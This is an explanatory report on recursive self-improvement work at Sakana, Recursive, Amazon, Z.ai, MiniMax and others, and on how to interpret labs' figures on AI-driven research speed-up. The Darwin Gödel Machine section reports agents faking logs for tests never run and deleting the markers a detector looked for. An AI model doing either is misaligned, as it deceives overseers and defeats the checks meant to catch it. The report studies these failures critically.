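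Ball was more accurate about what labs were doing than about what they had announced. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all given AI a substantial part in developing their models, and executives at all three discussed RSI openly. But "every frontier AI lab" would also include Meta and xAI, and perhaps Microsoft. Meta's kernels, xAI's software project and Microsoft's open-source agents don't amount to a public plan to have AI build its own successor.

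## What specialist companies, Chinese developers and academic groups are doing

Several smaller developers have public plans for AI to build better AI. Sakana AI in Tokyo has set up a laboratory for it, and investors have put $650 million into Recursive, the San Francisco and London company where Jeff Clune works. In China, Z.ai has told its shareholders that its next models will train in environments that earlier models build. Most of the published results come from small models and public benchmarks, so they are easier to check than the largest US labs' internal work, but they don't show how well the same methods would work on a frontier model.

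### Sakana AI

Sakana AI opened its RSI Lab in June 2026 to use AI to redesign how AI is developed. The plan has four phases. Sakana would first build models designed for agents rather than chat, then use them in an automated scientist. In the third phase, agents would write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on. In the last phase, "democratized AI", countries without huge data centres could build their own systems this way.

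Sakana has worked on automating parts of AI research since 2024. In a project with Oxford and Cambridge, a language model invented DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training other language models on people's preferences. A later system, ShinkaEvolve, evolves programs roughly as AlphaEvolve does. It found a new way to balance the load in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few parts of the network.

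The company is betting mainly that self-improvement can work with modest computing power. As evidence it cites ShinkaEvolve, which solved a hard optimisation problem after trying only 150 programs. Needing few trials helps when each one takes a lot of computing. But if each trial were a two-week training run and a lab could run eight at a time, 150 trials would take about nine months on a cluster that few countries have to spare. ShinkaEvolve's result is encouraging for problems where each trial needs little computing, which excludes frontier training.

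### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana's best-known system is the AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues first described in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model proposes research ideas in an area of machine learning, rates them, and searches the literature to drop those that someone has already published.
2. A coding agent writes the experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again. The first version started from working code that people supplied, while the second writes its own and explores several branches of experiments, continuing with the promising ones.
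3. The system records the results, plots them and decides what to run next.
4. It writes the paper section by section and looks for work to cite.
5. Another language model reviews the paper and scores it, using the kind of form that conference reviewers fill in.

In 2025, Sakana submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

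The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers independently had that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance was 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 97%, and the expected number was about two. One out of three is therefore slightly worse than you'd expect from ordinary submissions. Sakana's staff had also picked the three from a larger set, so people did some of the judging that a researcher normally does.

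The workshop acceptance shows that a system can turn an idea into a paper that experts in the field find respectable, which no system could do a few years earlier. It is much weaker evidence that the idea was good, because workshops welcome preliminary work, this one was looking for negative results, and reviewers rarely rerun the code. Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

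Passing peer review is an odd goal for automated AI research, because a lab that wants a better model needs a method that works and doesn't need a well-written paper about it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana built with researchers at the University of British Columbia in 2025, comes closer to self-improvement. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs are practically impossible for real software, the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

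It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the software around it. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, but weaker agents can still be chosen.
2. A language model reads the parent's logs from tasks it failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
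4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive matters because a change may lead to improvements only several generations later. If the program kept just the best agent, it would discard such changes.

Over 80 rounds, the agents' score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. The language model's weights stayed the same, so all of the gain came from the harness.

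The test for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps also affects how it makes the next one. This system partly meets that test, since the agent that solves coding tasks also edits the code, but the rules for picking parents never change. A later system called Hyperagents also lets the agents modify the part that makes the modifications.

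A rising score can't settle the question, because a fixed procedure can also produce one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, sets out a cleaner test. Take the old and the new improvement procedure, start both from the same system with the same budget, and compare how much each one adds:

Δ*G* = (*J*<sub>new</sub> − *J*<sub>start</sub>) − (*J*<sub>old</sub> − *J*<sub>start</sub>).

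*J* is the score on tasks that neither procedure has seen. Suppose the system starts at 40, the old procedure raises it to 46 and the new one raises it to 51. Then Δ*G* is 11 − 6 = 5, and the new procedure improves the system more. But Δ*G* would also be 5 if both procedures made the system worse, with the old one lowering its score to 30 and the new one to 35, so the survey also calls for reporting the absolute gains.

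Sakana and its partners ran something close to this test. In one version of their experiment, the original agent made every modification, and the score still rose, but by less. That is decent evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents, at least on coding tasks and over 80 rounds.

The system also cheated. One agent wrote log entries for tests it had never run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such false entries, an agent deleted the markers their detector looked for. Sakana now describes such shortcuts, and changes that pass a benchmark but fail in real use, as the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

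### Start-ups

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation. Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, runs it. According to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its lead investors, he has seven co-founders, including Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on self-improvement at Google DeepMind. Four employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. The company wants to automate the scientific method, starting with AI research. Its first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", though nobody has explained how to measure that.

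When Recursive launched, The Decoder noted that it hadn't published any concrete technical results. A month later, the company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small one as fast as possible, and speeding up GPU kernels. Recursive's system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It runs many of these threads at once.

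The small-model benchmark is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set prediction error on eight GPUs in the least time. METR (2026) notes that the contest resembles real pre-training research and that some contributions have proved useful elsewhere. Muon, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's weights), was used in the contest before it was used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents. A record can therefore matter outside the contest, though the task is as well defined as those in RE-Bench.

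These results don't meet Socher's own standard. According to NDTV (2026), he says that asking one AI to improve another is just improvement, and that RSI requires the whole process of having ideas, implementing them and validating them to run automatically. Recursive's system automates that process for a target someone gives it, so by the test above, the company has not yet demonstrated RSI.

Ricursive Intelligence is a separate company with a similar name. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded it after leading Google's work on AlphaChip, which uses AI to lay out computer chips. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. It plans to use AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI. Each cycle would be slow, because a new chip takes far longer to make than a new training script. AlphaChip should count as Google's result, not the start-up's.

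*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the start-up Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs in which 18 frontier models worked on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, some for as long as eight days with eight GPUs. Prime Intellect did this because it thinks claims about self-improvement go beyond the evidence. It ran each model several times, which makes lucky results easier to spot. Judged by the six questions, this project is testing for the capability rather than building it, even though the models did much the same work as Recursive's system.

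### Amazon's A-Evolve-Training

Most public experiments in automated AI research use tiny models. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, instead describes agents that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights for a public logic-puzzle contest. The agents worked for several weeks with no human help between the initial setup and the final entry.

People first built a working training setup. In each round, eight coding agents each received a fresh copy of it. One reran the original recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training. Another agent then summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round. The meta agent could not alter its own basic rules.

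The team first tried specialised agents that handed work to each other, like a human research group. That failed because errors in half-finished work piled up and nobody could tell which change had caused which result. In the version that worked, the agents kept no memory between rounds and always began from the original setup.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
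| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, so the agents closed six points of the seven-point gap between the starting recipe and that entry. They placed eighth out of about 4,000 entries.

By round 3, the agents had found that they could raise the internal score by training harder on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, but this hardly changed the leaderboard score. For round 4, the meta agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

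That is a little generous, because people had already written rules requiring the meta agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The agent applied those rules sensibly to a situation its designers hadn't spelled out, which is useful and is what a good junior researcher would do.

The leaderboard score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The system read the leaderboard after every round to decide what to try next, so it was partly optimising for the score used to evaluate it. The last two gains were one point each, and Shi and colleagues had already found that chance differences between runs in this setting could obscure small improvements. They acknowledge that they ran one campaign, on one base model, with one benchmark. They have since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but say this only shows that the loop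 runs at those sizes, since there is no human result to compare it with.

### Whether experiments like this lead anywhere

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AI by itself is nonsense. He said computer systems have improved themselves for decades through evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, but that doing the research that leads to a more powerful successor is much harder. To do that, he said, a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

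Bentley is right that the model improved in A-Evolve-Training played no part in the research. It solved logic puzzles, so the next round began with the same researchers. Shi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say their result doesn't mean that recursive self-improvement is close to solved.

Bentley's conditions seem too strict. A system can speed up AI research without better hardware, because better algorithms get more out of existing chips. This can continue only until experiments run short of computing power, and he doesn't show when that would happen.

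Yang, a sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), makes two narrower objections. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is still poor at judging its own results. Both fit A-Evolve-Training, where people chose the contest and the agents would probably have kept accepting their 0.93 result without an outside leaderboard.

### Academic groups

Researchers have applied the idea of recursive self-improvement outside AI development. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence for claims of such self-improvement, cites work on quantitative trading and urban navigation.

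Two university projects are closer to AI research and are much like Amazon's. *AutoTrainess* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to post-train a model with up to 4 billion weights. The agent follows ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and keeping records, because the researchers found that coding skill alone isn't enough for such long jobs.

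*RSI-Master* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Carnegie Mellon and Waterloo, tries to stop agents from hacking experiments to get higher scores and from fixing on an early idea and refining it endlessly. Its system, which includes measures against both problems, post-trained a model with 35 billion weights to 41.2% on a coding benchmark, compared with 37.4% for the version the model's own developers had prepared for users. That is impressive, but the developers' version also had to be a good general assistant, so the two teams probably had different goals.

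*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, is more informative about how much recursion contributes. A general AI model wrote programs for simulated robot arms and revised them over many rounds. For comparison, the same model also wrote a new program from scratch each time. The revised program did better in 26 of 34 rounds. But the new programs varied so much, from 4 to 44 successes out of 45, that the best of them often matched the best revision. Building on earlier work made progress more reliable but did not clearly improve the best result.

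In a second experiment on the source of this advantage, revision beat rewriting by about 10 successes out of 45, and by nearly 9 when the model got no test results on its previous version. Most of the benefit therefore came from having something to start from. The experiment covered only three campaigns, and the task was writing robot programs rather than improving AI models, but the method would work just as well on research agents.

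### China's five levels

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper proposes five levels of AI self-improvement but does not describe an AI that fits its title. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises the levels. At the lowest, an AI carries out improvement procedures that people have designed, and at the next it begins to choose how to improve itself. At later levels it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after its release. At the highest, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and successor systems inherit it.

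On this scale, A-Evolve-Training is clearly past the first level, since its agents chose which changes to make. The meta agent also rewrote its search instructions, which resembles the top level, but only within fixed rules and for one contest. The levels are therefore less neatly ordered than their numbering.

The authors give no date for reaching the top. They expect software engineering to get there more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and want verified test environments so that developers can check each update before using it. They also warn that the computing power needed to develop and test each successor could cost more than the improvement is worth, and that a system that seems to be getting more capable may instead be learning to exploit its tests.

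Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Live Science that the paper isn't a practical road map. She said it describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to set a limit just before that model.

### What Chinese companies say

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has the most explicit plan. In September it raised about $5 billion, and its stock exchange filing defined the term "Fully Self Training". According to Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the next GLM model will train in environments built by the previous one, forming a recursive self-improvement loop with three parts. Models will generate and filter training data, partly by playing against each other. Agents will turn real tasks into training environments, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers. Models will also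 help optimise the software that trains and runs them.

By the six questions, this is almost entirely building rather than testing, because the results go straight into the next model's weights. "Fully" is an exaggeration, since people will still spot-check the data. Z.ai is describing a plan, as it had published neither the model nor a paper on the method when it filed.

Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026) reports that about 60% of the proceeds will go to next-generation models and the self-training system. Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* adds that this 60% also pays for computing power, including what Z.ai needs to serve its customers, so only part of the roughly $3 billion is for self-improvement.

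MiniMax says it already automates some of its AI research. In March 2026 it released M2.7, which it called its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reported that the model did 30% to 50% of the work in some research and development scenarios.

The figure refers only to daily work on reinforcement learning, as Raschka explains in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Researchers define an experiment, and M2.7 reads the logs, works out why a number has changed, fixes code and adjusts settings. In a separate experiment, the model spent 100 rounds modifying a programming scaffold without help and raised its score on MiniMax's own tests by 30%. Raschka treats both figures as examples of how MiniMax uses the model, because the company hasn't given enough detail for anyone to reproduce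 them. They are still good evidence that MiniMax is using the capability, and modifying the scaffold also counts as building it.

There is little evidence about whether the other big Chinese developers are automating AI research. In August 2026, DeepSeek developed a harness that lets its models carry out long tasks with more autonomy. Such a harness could run research, but most of its uses are unrelated to AI research. ByteDance employs some of the people behind the five levels, which indicates what those people are interested in but not how ByteDance trains its models.

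Job advertisements might show more of what companies are working on, since a company has to tell applicants something true about the work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked at six companies for Epoch AI: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They report nothing about automating AI research, and it does not appear in their list of research areas, which includes coding agents, robotics and car cockpits.

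This isn't evidence that the companies lack interest. Wu and colleagues were asking about chips, locations and products, and a company can automate its research with engineers it hired to do something else. For example, Wu and colleagues found no MiniMax job postings for coding agents in June, three months after the company had announced that its model was debugging its training code.

A shortage of computing power may hold the Chinese companies back more than a lack of interest. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that US companies still appeared several months ahead and had more computing power, although Chinese researchers are very good at getting results from scarce hardware. Automated research needs computing power both to run the agents and to run their experiments.

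### Verdicts by the six questions

| Developer | Aim | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | Redesign AI development with AI | The AI Scientist's workshop paper; an agent that improved its own code | Building, on a small scale |
| Recursive | Automate science, beginning with AI research | Leading results on three benchmarks | Building |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Use AI to design chips for better AI | Its founders' earlier work at Google | Building, through hardware |
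| Prime Intellect | Measure how well models do research | 153 runs with 18 models | Testing, in this project |
| Amazon | Post-train large models without people | A rise from 0.80 to 0.86 in one contest | Building; no sign yet of use in its main models |
| *AutoTrainess* and *RSI-Master* teams | Have agents post-train models | Gains on models of up to 35 billion weights | Building, on a small scale |
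| *The Last AI Built by Humans* team | Classify self-improving systems | A five-level scale | Neither; the paper is a framework |
| Z.ai | Train each model in environments its predecessor builds | A stock exchange filing | Building, judging by its plan |
| MiniMax | "Self-evolution" of its models and its organisation | Internal figures for M2.7 | Using and building |
| DeepSeek | No clear public aim | A general harness for agents | Too little evidence |
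| ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot | No clear public aim | Little beyond ByteDance's part in the five-level paper | Too little evidence |

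## How to read the figures labs publish on their own speed-up

MiniMax's "30% to 50%" is a share of the work and Anthropic's "80%" is a share of the code, so neither figure measures speed. In its November report, OpenAI sorts such figures by whether they describe the inputs to AI research, the research process or the outputs, meaning better models. The scheme works for other companies too. Inputs are the easiest to count and the least informative. We want to know about outputs, but people, computing power and AI all contribute to them, so it is hard to say how much of a change comes from AI.

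| Kind of figure | Examples | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Spending per researcher, hours of agent work | How far agents have spread through a lab | Whether their work was any good |
| Process | Share of tasks agents complete, human interventions, experiments run | Which parts of the work agents can take over | How much faster the whole goes |
| Outputs | Points gained per year on an index of model ability | Whether models are improving faster | How much of the change is due to AI |

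### Spending and agent hours

OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of agent work a day in mid-August 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one in ten researchers exceeds, daily use rose from $7,000 in August to $11,000 in September and $23,000 in October. The 90th-percentile figure was almost ten times the median in October, up from about seven times in September.

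OpenAI calculates these sums at the list prices an outside customer would pay, not at what the work costs the company. They also rise when staff switch to a more expensive model, or when a model reasons for longer on the same task. An agent can cost as much working all night on a bad idea as on a good one.

Measuring agent use in hours avoids the problem with prices. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. For October, Infobae reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

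The 3.1 is per human workday, but the 5.7 is per calendar day, which includes weekends, when agents run and most people don't work. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is 5.7 × 7/5, or about 8 per human workday. On that assumption, agent use grew about 2.6 times between the two reports, not the 1.8 times you get by dividing 5.7 by 3.1.

We can't convert agent-workdays into extra researchers. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person all morning, or spend four hours on a mistake that a colleague would spot at once. Many of the hours also run in parallel, and one person still has to make sense of the results. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%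 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI said in September that its counts of concurrent agents include subagents, which other agents start, so a single request can count as several agents.

The share of code that AI writes has a similar weakness. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If agents take over 80 of them, the AI share is 80% and the team produces no more than before. If people keep writing their 100 lines and agents add 400, the share is still 80%, but the team produces five times as much code. We can't infer anything about speed from the share without also knowing the total, and even the total measures only code.

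### How often agents succeed

To estimate how often its agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI agent grade researchers' sessions. For its September report, this classifier looked for evidence of how each task had ended, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The November report gives these success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
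| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are more useful than the spending figures because the tasks come from real work. METR, by contrast, chose the tasks in RE-Bench because a program could score them.

The classifier doesn't always establish whether a task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes from its September charts. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published rate is 40/70, or 57%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI has since updated its method, as Ramez Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so we shouldn't join the September and November figures into one line.

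The figures also depend on estimates of how long tasks take people. Someone who knows a codebase well may need only 20 minutes for a task that a classifier puts at three hours. If the classifier often overestimates this much, agents will seem to manage much longer tasks than they do.

The trend from March to October has another problem, which OpenAI acknowledges. Researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose they delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for the systems that serve models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall rate is

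0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%.

If monitoring grows to three fifths of the tasks, the overall rate becomes 57%, although the agents are no better at either job.

There is some reason to suspect such a shift. Between January and August, agents at OpenAI did notably more work monitoring runs and giving technical help. Agents are good at both, and in the November figures they successfully answered 72% of technical questions. But OpenAI measured the growth in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and many of these jobs may be too short to affect the rates for longer tasks.

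The success rate can also understate how much the agents have improved, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder problems. OpenAI also found that staff were delegating more high-level and long tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this bias, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI could correct for much of the change in the mix of tasks by weighting October's success rate on each type of task by that type's share in March, as statisticians adjust for age when comparing death rates in two countries. Giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks would be better still. Until OpenAI does either, "agents succeed twice as often on what researchers now ask of them" is a safer reading than "agents are twice as good".

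Success rates for each type of work depend less on the mix of tasks. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and evaluating models, which is one of the jobs Z.ai plans to hand to its own models. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output in August, but that measure probably undercounts planning, because a one-sentence decision can matter more than a thousand lines of code.

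### What a success rate is worth in time

A 46% success rate doesn't mean that agents save 46% of the time. Take a task that a researcher could do in three hours. The researcher spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *q*, the researcher's expected time in hours is

0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 3.

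At March's 23% success rate, the average time is 2.8 hours, so the agent hardly helps. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. But if requesting and checking the work take a full hour, the March agent makes the researcher about 10% slower, and the October agent gives a speed-up of only 1.15. These estimates leave out the useful pieces of failed attempts and whatever the researcher does while the agent runs, so the real gain may well be larger. Still, the effect of checking time shows why staff complaints about poor work that needs close review matter as much as the success rate.

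Human interventions also make these figures harder to interpret. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one intervention, while the November figures are for agents working on their own. Counting interventions gives "yes, carry on" the same weight as a hint that solves the problem. It would help to know how many minutes of a researcher's attention each success took, since agents are supposed to save that time.

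Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is quite persuasive. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other things. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. Nobody stayed away to make a number look good, but the evidence covers only troubleshooting.

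### Asking the staff

Labs also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October, treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls, and people had put little effort into them.

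People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. The 19% is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, but people's ability to judge their own speed has probably not improved as much as the tools have.

Repeating the experiment has become harder. METR began a larger one in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. AI probably helps these developers more than others, so the measured benefit is too small without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

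In its 2026 report on its own AI usage survey, METR calls surveys flawed but useful. Their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its framing, coarse questions and small sample.

OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, losing 40% of the staff would leave 60% of the output, so agents would have to raise output by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, to make up for the loss. The same calculation for computing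 power gives 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

Both numbers could be too high, because a team could drop its least useful experiments first and so lose less than 30% of its output. Suddenly losing agents would also disrupt people who have rebuilt their working day around them, even if they managed well enough before. The trade was also hypothetical, and nobody actually had to give up a colleague. But it is easier for researchers to think about than working at one twelfth of their present speed, which they have never experienced, because they have some experience of being short of staff or GPUs.

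### From faster tasks to faster research

Even perfect figures for every task would not give the end-to-end speed-up, because the work AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before. Amdahl's law applies here as it did to coding. If a share *p* of the work is done *s* times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose agents make 60% of the work in a project five times faster. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.12), or about 1.9. A project that took 100 days now takes 52, and people spend 40 of those on the work that agents haven't sped up. That work's share of the project has risen from 40% to 77%. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort.

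Faster agents would not help this lab much more. If they did their 60% of the work instantly, the overall speed-up would be 1/0.4, or 2.5. If they stayed five times faster but could do 80% of the work, it would be about 2.8. So once agents are fairly fast, which tasks they can do matters more than how quickly they do them, and the weak results for particular kinds of work deserve at least as much attention as the best ones.

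The formula also shows how AI could automate parts of Google's research without any significant end-to-end acceleration, as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found. If agents made a fifth of Google's research three times as fast, the whole would go only 1.15 times as fast. Google could easily miss a change this small among the ordinary ups and downs of research, or notice it and not call it significant. The finding would be much easier to use if Google stated the smallest acceleration it would have counted as significant.

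Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same mix of work as before, which may not be true. If coding had taken half of Anthropic engineers' time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would have let them finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, so either a line of code is now worth less or people use more code per project, perhaps by building a tool to test something they would once have guessed.

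In a July 2026 note, METR worked out what the eightfold rise would mean if the new code were as good as the old. One of its calculations uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that allows one input to partly replace another. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. All the models METR tried gave a factor above 2. But these results also depend on the new code being no wordier than code from before 2025, which is doubtful for code written by agents. METR's result is about researchers' output, and better AI models also require computing power.

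### Adding a limit on computing power

Return to the lab whose staff work 1.9 times as fast. Suppose its computers were busy 80% of the time before agents arrived. They can run at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many experiments as before. If progress depends on the number of experiments, the lab gets only 1.25 times faster and the rest of the gain ends up in a queue. With *c* as the number of times more experiments the computers can run,

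overall speed-up = the smaller of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) and *c*.

If the lab also buys 25% more computers, *c* rises to 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.6, which is still below 1.9. The lab would need about 54% more computers to make full use of its researchers' new speed.

A real lab will usually do somewhat better than the limit this formula predicts, because researchers with more time can choose better experiments, test ideas on smaller models or make the code more efficient. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, got more training out of the same chips. But adding agents without adding computers will still bring smaller and smaller gains.

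The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI found that this number rose along with the use of Codex, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the rise could come from quicker researchers, more GPUs or both.

### Indexes of model ability

An index of model ability combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154. Naam's rule of thumb is that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, so a steady rise on the index already represents exponential growth in task length.

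OpenAI has an internal index that mixes public benchmarks with its own. By that measure, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests and cover different periods, as TechRadar notes, so the 17% difference could come entirely from the choice of benchmarks rather than from OpenAI moving faster than the field. To show acceleration, OpenAI would have to compare its present rate with its own earlier rate on the same index.

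METR made that comparison for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after weighing other evidence, METR put the acceleration on well-specified tasks at roughly 2 and thought it could be from 1.3 to 3.

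The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the trend. Including internal models gives a better picture of what a lab can do, but it means outsiders can't reproduce the estimate from what Anthropic has published. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

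Labs can also understate their speed-up. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate the figure, since a high one may please investors but may also mean that a model has crossed a threshold in the lab's safety policy.

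### How much of the change is due to AI

Scores on an index can start rising faster for reasons unrelated to AI agents. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as other models.

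That earlier change can't explain much of METR's result, because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes nearly all of it. But it shows that a new training method can almost double the rate of progress, and another might have done the same at Anthropic. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

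METR was confident that faster growth in training runs had not contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Naam is more doubtful, arguing that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The two positions are partly compatible because a lab can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

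If progress doubles from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is about as much help as a good year of hiring might give. Its high figure of 3 implies about 2.1 times, which means AI contributes more than all of the company's other resources together.

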